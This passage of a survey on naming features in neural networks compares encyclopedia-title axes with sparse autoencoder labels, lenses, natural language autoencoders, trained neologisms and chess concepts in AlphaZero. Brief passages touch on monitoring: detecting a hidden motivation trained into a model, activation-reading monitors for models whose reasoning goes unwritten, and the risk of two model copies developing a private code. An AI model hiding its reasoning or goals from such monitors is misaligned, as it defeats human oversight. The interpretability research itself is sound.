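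For current language models, the difficulty starts earlier, because most titles are longer than one token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to an activation affects what the model is likely to write, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it has a direction for "black" but none for "black hole". The category titles that Simhi and Markovitch used average more than four words.

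*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) points out that averaging the directions of the separate tokens would not solve the problem, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. Their method, Concept Lens, puts the phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to keep the concept in mind and then continues with an unrelated statement about the capital of France. They record the activations during that statement, subtract the average activation at each position, and combine the remainders into one vector. Since the statement is always the same, differences between the vectors for two phrases should come from the phrases. A further calculation converts the vector to other layers.

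They tested this with 500 words that are single tokens in all five of the models they studied, so each word already had a direction. They split each word in two ("airport" into "air" and "port"), derived a vector from the pieces, and looked for the nearest of the 500 known directions. The nearest direction was the right one for 98.0 to 99.8 percent of the words, depending on the model. Using the first piece alone, or the average of the two, was right for at most 66.8 percent.

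There is also some evidence that the models use these directions. Gong and colleagues took sentences that a model can complete only by way of an unstated concept. For example, to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the model has to get to "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". The researchers removed the unstated concept's direction from the activations and added the direction of a different concept. In 15.7 to 59.4 percent of trials, depending on the model, the answer that fits the new concept entered the model's ten most likely answers and the old answer dropped out. With random directions, this happened in at most 1.6 percent of trials.

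In the same experiments, Gong and colleagues tested Template Lens, an older method that prepares a vector in advance for each concept on a fixed list. Their list had 38,400 concepts but included only 25.7 percent of those needed for the 2,400 test sentences, so Template Lens placed the right concept in its top ten for only 19.9 to 23.5 percent of the sentences. When they added the missing concepts, the figure rose to between 67.5 and 80.8 percent, which suggests that missing names caused far more of the failures than poor ranking did.

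Gong and colleagues avoid the gap by having the model under study propose candidate phrases, so the names are no longer agreed beforehand. But their method of turning a phrase into a direction doesn't depend on where the phrase came from, so it should work for encyclopedia titles too. It would give the direction route better title vectors than a bare embedding, though nobody seems to have published a test of this.

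### A dated snapshot

An obvious objection is that Wikipedia keeps changing, whereas a standard of measurement must stay fixed. Gabrilovich and Markovitch wanted an encyclopedia that people constantly update, and their list of concepts grew by about 40 percent in four months.

In the activation route, adding articles can shift even the old axes. A word's weights all include the multiplier log(n / df), which shrinks as the word appears in a larger share of the articles. If new articles raise a word's frequency from one article in 1,000 to one in 500, its multiplier falls from 3 to about 2.7 with base-10 logarithms. Its raw weight then falls in every article that contains it, even those that haven't been edited. In the direction route, a title's vector depends only on the title and the model, so new titles can lower an old title's rank but cannot change its cosine.

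The usual remedy is to work from a dated copy, as all the Wikipedia studies described here did in some form. The date then becomes part of the standard's name, like the edition of a printed encyclopedia. This fixes the axes completely, but they go out of date. Simhi and Markovitch used a copy from 2020, and the list for their virus sentence included COVID-19 pandemic in Europe and COVID-19 pandemic in Asia. With a copy from 2018, a feature that responds to the pandemic could at best have been placed under a title like Disease outbreaks. The 2020 copy has the same gap for later events.

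An ageing encyclopedia is less of a problem for features than it would be for a long series of human ratings, because a feature's position on the axes can be recalculated. Anyone who has kept the model and the feature's direction, or the texts that activated the feature, can repeat the calculation with a newer copy of the encyclopedia and use that copy to compare old and new models. The names in earlier publications will still refer to the earlier copy, so a reader who wants to know exactly what a title covered has to look up the article as it stood at the date of that copy.

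## The case for finding features first and naming them afterwards

A list of names drawn up before anyone examines a network may lack a name for something the network has learned. It may also include concepts that match nothing in the network. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, raise this second problem with image classifiers that work from a preset list of concepts. Their builders often ask a language model which concepts would help to recognise each class, then train the classifier to detect them. The network may not be able to detect these concepts, and some aren't even visible in a picture. Rao and colleagues therefore look first for what the network already represents, then for names.

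On this view, the features are facts about the network, and a name is a description that anyone can correct later without changing the feature. The description can also be as long as necessary. If a feature responds to one narrow way of writing about a subject, a sentence can describe that, while a title from a fixed list can at best name the subject.

### How a feature gets its label

The usual procedure starts with a sparse autoencoder. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026), Shin and Kim applied one to E5, a model that search systems use to turn each sentence into a single vector. They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on the 1,024-entry vectors E5 produced for about 3.8 million sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It keeps the 32 strongest features for each sentence and sets the rest to zero, instead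 of using the penalty on feature strengths described earlier. The vectors rebuilt from these features accounted for about 93 percent of the variance in the originals.

The next step is to collect the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Shin and Kim took the top ten or so sentences and asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for the pattern those sentences share. The model wrote a label and assigned a category such as "entity" or "topic". If it found no shared pattern, it marked the feature as unlabelable.

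Their pipeline ends there, but many others add a test of the label on new text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known version in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 some passages with a neuron's activation marked on every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and guessed the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. If aᵢ is the true activation on token i and gᵢ the guess, with averages ā and ḡ, the score is the correlation

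r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)² )

Suppose a feature has activations 0, 8, 0, 2 and 0 on the words "Beatles", "Ramones", "guitar", "punk" and "London" (the numbers are invented). A model given the label "the band the Ramones" might guess 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which scores 0.97. Given the label "names of bands", it might guess 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which scores 0.53. A label that is too broad therefore scores lower, although the score depends heavily on the passages tested.

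### One band, one number and a style of review

Shin and Kim report labels of very different kinds, some from the automated pipeline and others from people who read the sentences.

| Feature | Label | Sentences that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| 11440 | The Ramones | Statements about the punk band and its members |
| 9689 | Music critical reception | Summaries of what critics thought of a song or album |
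| 7400 | Critical reception of media | Summaries of the reception of films and albums |
| 311 | Disaster impact | Statements about where a storm did most damage |
| 230 | Reference to number 21 | "His uniform number was 21" |
| 8408 | The phrase "There is" | "What else is there?" |
| 11 | Rosetta and Rose entities | Statements about the program Rosetta or Rosemont Elementary |
| 1427 | "Ajax" | Statements about a football club, a ship and a Greek hero |

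An encyclopedia has an exact title for the Ramones. Feature 9689 could be given the title Music criticism, but that is much broader than the feature and would miss the formula its sentences share ("received generally favorable reviews from music critics"). Feature 1427 has the opposite problem, since an encyclopedia divides it among three articles. Their titles share a name, which is obvious when they are seen together, but someone who saw only the top title would think the feature was about a football club.

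Shin and Kim also checked whether a label matched what its feature does. They searched for sentences similar to one about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery, then repeated the search with feature 4940, labelled "Industrial Safety", set to zero. The top-ranked sentence fell to ninth, and sentences about changes to rules and permits moved up. This result fits the label, and it is one of several case studies they report.

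Shin and Kim chose the sentences that produced the model's activations. Wikipedia articles on albums and films usually have a passage on critical reception written in stock phrases, and articles on storms are similarly formulaic. A collection of novels would presumably have produced few features tied to such passages. The method therefore still involves human choice. People choose a corpus, which affects the features and their labels, instead of choosing a list of names as users of a titled dictionary do.

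### From neurons to autoencoders and back

Bills and colleagues labelled neurons, not autoencoder features, and most of their explanations scored poorly. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, says about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a small one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model scored much higher, and such features became what researchers usually label.

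By 2026 the pipeline had spread beyond research on chatbots. In *ExpertLens*, Sokli, Roberts and colleagues (2026) use it on search models that pass each text through six small subnetworks and mix their outputs in varying proportions. To find out which subjects each subnetwork handles, they decompose the document vectors with a sparse autoencoder and have a language model label the features. They automate the labels because labelling thousands of features by hand would be impractical.

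Cammarata now thinks the autoencoder was unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as a single job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

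His account of how neurons come to have several meanings is a good argument for free descriptions. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Matching the neuron to a list of titles would probably give Do it yourself, and its response to the bare letters would then look like an error. A free description can cover both uses and explain how they are linked.

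He also finds that the breadth of a neuron's concept depends on the size of the network. He retrained an image model at sizes differing by up to a factor of 300. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. A fixed list would therefore need both broad and narrow titles, and researchers would have to look at the network to know which apply.

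It is uncertain how well such labels hold on unfamiliar text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, asks which documents Goodfire used for its results on neurons, and suggests testing the explanations on gibberish, on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The same uncertainty applies to any label written from top passages, because the label summarises what a feature did on one body of text.

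Some evidence suggests that the descriptions are good enough to use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by reading their top passages, their automated descriptions and the words that a lens associates with them. They then used these neurons to detect harmful text without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They would be unlikely to do this well if the descriptions were badly wrong, but the passages and lens words also guided the choice, so the descriptions can't account for all of the result.

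### Translating activations directly into text

Other tools skip the list of features and go straight from an activation to words. The Jacobian lens, described in the previous section, does this one token at a time. It depends on an average over many positions in text, some of which add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which groups the activations at each layer into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each cluster and combines the estimates with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. The J++ lens was better than the Jacobian lens at revealing the unstated intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it still returns single tokens.

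Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, see this as a general limit. Lenses and sparse autoencoders both describe an activation as a weighted sum of pieces from a fixed set, whether the pieces are tokens or learned features. Their own tool produces paragraphs instead. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, takes in an activation h and writes a text z. Another copy, the reconstructor, takes in z alone and tries to rebuild h. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

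‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. To report the result, they divide this average error by the error from always guessing the mean activation, and subtract the ratio from 1. A score of 0 is therefore no better than the mean, and 1 is perfect. Both copies first practise on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

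That formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a code that only they can use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the useful information must be in the texts' ordinary meaning.

The researchers also tested whether editing the verbalizer's text would change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the text, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The edit succeeded about half the time, and the couplet then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

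The texts also contain made-up claims. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and those repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. The texts mostly agreed with the sparse autoencoder features active at the same point, though they were often more specific.

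If themes are the dependable part of these texts, a ranked list of encyclopedia titles might capture many of them by itself. The list could include wrong titles but not invented quotations. This is an inference from how the two methods work, and no experiment seems to have compared them. Free text is clearly better when the content is a relation rather than a subject, such as "even numbers are rewarded", which no combination of titles could express.

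In one test, Anthropic reports, natural language autoencoders helped an automated investigator find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The investigator succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time when it had the autoencoders but not the training data behind the motivation. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The method takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation.

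In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that turning activations into text is proving tractable, whereas a full account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to reach. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools for this, but does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Part of the motive is that newer models (Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2) solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so someone who reads only the written reasoning will miss more of what led to the answer.

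These tools do a somewhat different job from naming features. A verbalizer describes everything it can extract from one activation, which may contain many features. It doesn't divide the activation into parts or give each part a name that one could look up again in another passage.

### Learned features with names from a fixed list

Rao and colleagues combine learned features with fixed names. They work with CLIP, whose image encoder and text encoder place pictures and captions in a shared space. They train a sparse autoencoder on the image vectors of a large collection of pictures, without using any labels. Each feature c then has a direction p_c, taken from the decoder. They also run a vocabulary V of the 20,000 most frequent English words through the text encoder T, which gives one vector T(v) for each word v. The name of the feature is

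s_c = arg max over v in V of cos(p_c, T(v))

that is, the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the feature's direction. (The published formula has "arg min", but the surrounding text makes clear that they want the closest word.) CLIP's training pushes the vectors of matching pictures and captions towards a high cosine, so the cosine is a natural choice here. The names came out as words like "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep", and the pictures that most activated "asleep" showed sleeping animals of several species. Rao and colleagues chose these examples from the features with high cosines, so they are among the best cases.

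In a user study, the researchers sampled features whose best cosine was high, intermediate or low, and showed people the pictures that activated each feature most. Participants judged whether the pictures shared a recognisable concept and, if so, how well the feature's name fitted it. They found the autoencoder's features more consistent than CLIP's own neurons. Features with lower best cosines were less consistent and less accurately named.

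This is the direction route of the previous section, applied to learned features and with only the top name kept. The formula returns a word for every feature, including those that no word fits, but the cosine gives some warning of a poor fit. It can't show whether the feature itself is incoherent or the vocabulary simply lacks the right word. (Other methods leave out the learned features and decompose each activation directly into concepts from the list.)

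Rao and colleagues expect a larger vocabulary to improve the names considerably. Encyclopedia titles would be an obvious choice, since they include people, places and events that a list of common words leaves out. But a language model has no separate text encoder that shares a space with its features, so the title vectors would have to come from a method like Concept Lens, although the formula would stay the same.

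### Different seeds, different features

If the features are facts about the network, two people who look for them in the same way should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent were shared between seeds. Shin and Kim used autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features, which were less stable than those that penalise the total of the feature strengths.

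Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up activations, rather than a complete list of what the network uses. That is reasonable, because several sets of directions can rebuild the same activations about equally well, and each may help someone understand the model. But it weakens the original argument against fixed lists. If the random seed partly determines which features the autoencoder learns, then a feature's number and label belong to one training run, and a later study that retrains the autoencoder may not find matching features.

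Everyone who downloads the same model gets the same neurons, which is one attraction of going back to them. Autoencoder features can differ between training runs. If we name them from a fixed list, we can check whether two runs each have a feature named "fog", but the shared names don't make the features any more alike.

### Features that stay silent

A feature can also be inactive in passages where its label implies it should be active. Chanin and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using first letters because the right answer is always known. They found features that seemed to detect words beginning with a particular letter but did not activate on some of them. For example, a "starts with S" feature was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. They call this feature absorption because the specific feature signals the first letter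 in place of the general one.

The penalty in the training formula makes this likely. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation is u + w. An autoencoder with features u and w reconstructs it with strengths 1 and 1, so the penalty is 2α. If the direction (u + w)/√2, which also has length 1, replaces w, that feature can reconstruct the activation alone, with a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41α. The reconstruction is equally exact and the penalty is lower, so training favours the version in which u is inactive on "short". This version has no disadvantage on other words, because "short" never occurs without its first letter.

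Encyclopedia subjects have the same structure, since a text about the Federal Reserve is always about a central bank. A feature labelled "central banks" might likewise be active for most central banks but not for the Federal Reserve. The passages that activate it most strongly would all fit the label, so they wouldn't show the gap. Testing the label on new text could reveal the gap only if that text included the Federal Reserve.

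Chanin and colleagues found that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity didn't remove absorption. Changing the training is more promising. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, train small and large dictionaries together, with each small one nested in the next. The smallest dictionary has to rebuild the activations with only a few features, so general features remain useful. This reduces absorption without eliminating it. A plain cosine with a fixed concept vector can't be affected by absorption, because it is calculated separately for each concept.

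### Comparing labels, and overlap among learned features

Free descriptions are hard to compare. Shin and Kim report one feature labelled "Critical reception of media" and another "Music critical reception". A reader can't tell whether the features differ in scope or two labellers described much the same thing in different words. To compare two models with thousands of labels each, someone has to decide which phrases are equivalent, a judgement that a fixed list was meant to settle in advance.

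One reply is that features can be compared without names. Researchers can run two networks on the same texts, record each feature's activation on every text, and pair the features from the two networks whose activations have the highest correlation. This works even if people have described the features differently. But it requires access to both models and a shared set of texts, and a reader of two published papers usually has only the labels.

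Overlap, the main objection to encyclopedia axes, also affects learned features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found that the features closest in direction to one for the Golden Gate Bridge included features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. Li, Michaud and colleagues found larger groupings in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), with features for mathematics and computer code together in one region.

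Shin and Kim appear to have found the opposite. The average cosine between their features was 0.04, and they describe the features as structurally independent. But an average over thousands of pairs can hide close neighbours. If a feature has five near-duplicates, each at a cosine of 0.9, and is at right angles to all the other features, its average cosine with the other 12,287 features is 4.5/12,287, or less than 0.0004. It would look exceptionally independent. Taking each feature's largest cosine, as in the measure described earlier, would expose the duplicates. Shin and Kim also used the average to decide which features to label, so their filter would not have removed such a group.

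Defenders of learned features can argue that overlap between them reflects the network, whereas overlap between ESA's columns depends on which words happen to appear in two articles. This is probably true of the features around the Golden Gate Bridge, but absorption also produces overlap. In the calculation above, the new feature for "short" has a cosine of 0.71 with the feature for "starts with S", although the two original directions were at right angles. A cosine of 0.71 between two learned features could therefore come from the network or from the penalty used to find them, and we can't tell which from the angle alone.

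## Whether encyclopedia titles cover what networks represent

Every encyclopedia title names something people have noticed and written about, but a network might represent things nobody has noticed. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing human words are not enough for understanding AI systems. They don't discuss encyclopedias, but their argument also applies to encyclopedia titles, since these are existing words.

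### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume, without proving it, that people and machines divide up the world differently. In their view, some concepts belong only to people, others belong only to machines, and even those that look shared, such as sentiment or code quality, would differ on careful inspection. Their example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which surprised expert players. They suggest that the program had recognised some general pattern on the board that people have yet to understand.

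They next assume that useful words are neither too specific nor too general. People would hardly ever use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Likewise, a full account of a network's calculations is too specific, and a record of its outputs alone is too general.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add that familiar labels make people more likely to see what they expect. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activation was a fairly good indicator of whether a text was positive or negative. They would call its concept sentiment-M (M for machine), as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. They conclude that people should coin words for machine concepts and learn their meanings through use.

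The problem with labels remains even with a very long list of titles, because the chosen title keeps its everyday meaning. Comparing the feature with the title's article would help somewhat.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe any new concept by combining existing words, but the description could be long and awkward. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat its description every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This concession makes their argument for new words much weaker against free descriptions. It does less to defend a fixed list of titles, because anyone naming features from the list can only choose or combine titles.

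*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes machine concepts that people could grasp with effort and a good explanation from "alien concepts", which nobody can translate into human terms. It conjectures that few or no alien concepts are vital to how a model behaves. If that is right, people could fill the important gaps in an encyclopedia by writing new articles.

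### What happens when researchers train a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a word to a language model by creating a new token, using it in ordinary prompts, and adjusting only that token's vector until the model gives the desired kind of answer. In one experiment, they had the model Gemma score its own answers and trained a word to mean "good" according to those scores. When they asked for a response that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused to help. Refusals were often the answers it scored lowest, so the word had revealed something about how Gemma does its scoring.

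Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly. They trained words for seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and wrong ones, with 2,100 examples for each word. On average, the words moved the model 92 percent of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the examples.

They also asked the model what each new word meant, and put its reply into the prompt in place of the word. A stronger model compiled the replies to twelve questions into a description of several sentences, which covered 83 percent of the distance on average. The first model's most common one-word synonym covered 25 percent, and the best synonym covered 39 percent. A long enough description in ordinary English therefore did nearly as well as a new word. A title is closer in length to a synonym than to a description,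 which suggests that whoever names a feature should use the article's text as well as its title.

Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. These synonyms are a risk for the direction route, because a model can associate an ordinary word with something no human reader would expect.

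People could already describe all seven kinds of answer, so these results can't show that models have concepts that people lack. The researchers came closer to this with answers that a stronger Gemini model would give a higher probability than a reference answer, a property that has no everyday name. With five examples in the prompt, 28 percent of the answers had this property, compared with 67 percent with a trained word. The model had learned the concept, but the experiment didn't test whether a person could.

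### Features that suit a title, and features that don't

Even setting aside machine-only concepts, many features that researchers have already found and understood would be hard to name with an encyclopedia title. The table sorts some of them by how well a title fits. These judgements are based on how titles and ESA work, and nobody seems to have measured the fit.

| What the feature responds to or does | Documented example | Nearest Wikipedia title | Fit |
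|---|---|---|---|
| A particular thing | The Golden Gate Bridge | Golden Gate Bridge | Good |
| A topic | Industrial safety | Occupational safety and health | Good |
| Grammar | The part of speech of the current word | Part of speech | Poor |
| Layout | The number of characters in a line | Line length | Poor |
| Output | Raising the probability of "John" | John (given name) | Partial |
| Tone | Positive or negative sentiment | Sentiment analysis | Poor |
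| A quantity | Temperature | Temperature | Names the quantity but not its value |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mentions the bridge, part of speech and line length among the things language models are known to represent. Titles suit the bridge and industrial safety because a text can be about them, and ESA measures what a text is about. Even for such subjects, the list of titles has to be long enough, and the one Gong and colleagues tested lacked most of the concepts they needed.

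Grammatical features are hard to name with Wikipedia titles, even though Wikipedia has articles on nouns and adverbs. A feature for adverbs responds to any text that uses one, whatever its subject, while the article on adverbs discusses adverbs themselves. ESA is especially unsuited to such features because it removes stop words and word endings before it counts anything. It would remove both words of "There is", a phrase for which Shin and Kim found a feature, and the ending that a feature for "-ing" responds to. The direction route keeps these words, but its vector for the title "Adverb" represents the idea of an adverb and may be largely unrelated to the direction that is active when the model reads one.

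Features that act on the output raise a different problem, because the activation route uses only the texts that activate them. The "John" neuron, for example, is active in texts that have no subject in common. A title could name the word, but not the neuron's effect on it. This should matter most in the final layers, where, according to *Verbalizable Representations*, representations tied to the words the model is about to produce replace abstract concepts.

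Tone is similarly independent of subject. A glowing restaurant review and a glowing film review share an attitude, but ESA would give them titles about food and cinema. In *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, Simhi and Markovitch say they tested their method only on collections of texts sorted by topic because their Wikipedia categories lacked the concepts needed for tasks like sentiment analysis. The high agreement they found between the original and conceptual vectors therefore applies to topics and may not extend to tone.

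Even with a better title, a single axis might represent some attitudes poorly. *MANCE* (2026), a method for erasing concepts from a model's activations, compares the single direction that best represents a concept overall with the directions that represent it around particular examples. For sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, the angles between the overall direction and the local ones were large, so one direction summarised the concept poorly. A single axis named after Wikipedia's article on sycophancy would have the same problem.

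*Verbalizable Representations* also gives a reason to doubt that directions derived from words can capture most of what a network represents. Most of the model's features can't be built from a few of the Jacobian lens's token directions. Titles might do better because they name many subjects that single tokens can't. But a title's direction also comes from words, so it may miss the same grammatical and internal features.

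### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is the best-studied case of human concepts in a network that didn't learn from people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game only by playing against itself. Chess players have built a vocabulary over centuries, and programmers have turned much of it into exact formulas.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for these human concepts inside the network. They scored positions from 100,000 recorded human games on many concepts. Some concepts came from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and they programmed another 116 themselves. For each concept and each layer, they trained a linear probe, which predicts the concept's score from a weighted sum of the network's activations. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others.

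The probes predicted many concepts with high but not perfect accuracy. For most concepts they did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so AlphaZero must have made the information easier to read as it learned. When McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's judgement of a position from piece counts alone, the weights approached the values human players give the pieces. Human terms therefore described much of what AlphaZero had learned.

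These concepts didn't describe everything in AlphaZero's network. As AlphaZero improved, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict from the network, then harder again. For many concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network, which suggests the later layers were doing something else. The researchers also split the activations into components without human labels, and most of the components in the later layers remained unexplained.

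This was also a generous test of coverage, because a probe can use thousands of labelled positions to find the best direction for a concept, while a titled dictionary is limited to the direction of the title's own vector.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people lacked. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, let z⁺ be the network's activations along the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ the activations along a worse one. The researchers looked for the vector v with the smallest total of absolute entries that satisfies

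v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step they compared. Such a vector represents something that the preferred plan has more of, or at least no less. (They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.) They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve advanced ideas.

They then discarded most of the vectors. A concept had to be teachable, which they tested by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it. They required that this student initially agree with the full version on fewer than 20 percent of these positions, which removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. A novelty test removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

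Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

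Together the four players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The study had four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain could come from easier puzzles, or from players learning to expect counterintuitive moves.

The grandmasters never saw names for the concepts, and the researchers had trouble naming them. The researchers describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. The individual ideas, such as sacrificing a piece or gaining space, were mostly familiar, but AlphaZero combined them in unfamiliar ways. An encyclopedia could probably have titles for the individual ideas but none for the concept that combines them.

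People may not need a name to understand a concept, though. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether someone understands a machine concept by asking them to predict it in new examples. The last round of puzzles was a similar test, and the players did better on it without a word for what they had learned.

### Concepts that fill a curve

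A titled dictionary gives each concept one axis, along which a text or feature can score higher or lower. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that many concepts in Llama 3.1 8B don't have this form. They wrote sets of sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as a day, a temperature, an age or a colour, and recorded the activations at layer 19. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds, with similar values close together. When they moved an activation gradually from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output also changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

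A simplified version of the days shows why one axis isn't enough. Place the seven days evenly around a circle, so that neighbours are about 51 degrees apart, and measure directions from its centre. On an axis pointing to Wednesday, Wednesday scores 1, but Tuesday and Thursday both score 0.62, so the score doesn't distinguish them. An axis for the title Week would give all seven days the same score if it pointed straight out of the plane of the circle. Two non-parallel axes within the plane would identify every day.

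Wikipedia has an article on each day of the week, so seven titles could also cover the days. It doesn't have an article for every temperature. Years are harder still, because sparse autoencoders can split them into features that may not match any title. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on the same activations and found that each feature covered only part of a manifold. Some features tracked the decade, for which Wikipedia has titles such as 1970s. Others tracked the last digit and were active once every ten years, and no encyclopedia is likely to have an article on years that end in 7.

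The title Temperature could therefore be right for a group of features but misleading for each one. To use the title well, a namer would have to find the group first, and the cosines between the features' directions were a poor guide to it. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other. It recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one they had not been looking for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Wikipedia already had an article on this, called Measurement uncertainty.

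One could attach a title to a region instead of an axis. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding concepts in activations, treats concepts such as animals or days of the week as subspaces or curved surfaces. Ideally, one can read everything relevant to the concept, and nothing else, from its region. The title would then identify the region an activation lies in, and a few coordinates would give its position there. Single axes would still be useful over short distances, since a small piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) makes this precise by placing linear concepts on the plane that touches a manifold at a point.

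### What a poor fit can reveal

A defender of fixed titles can accept all these gaps and reply that a dictionary doesn't have to name everything. Researchers can report how badly the best titles fit a feature, and the part of the feature that those titles leave unexplained shows where people need new names.

Both chess studies used this idea. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall score had its largest errors. In 12 of these positions the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured as part of an exchange. These errors led them to suggest that AlphaZero's network looks a little way ahead, which Stockfish's score doesn't cover because Stockfish does this in a separate search.

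Schut and colleagues used the same principle to test whether a concept was novel. They reconstructed each concept vector as closely as they could from the main directions in the network's activations on human games, then did the same using activations on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from human games was consistently less accurate.

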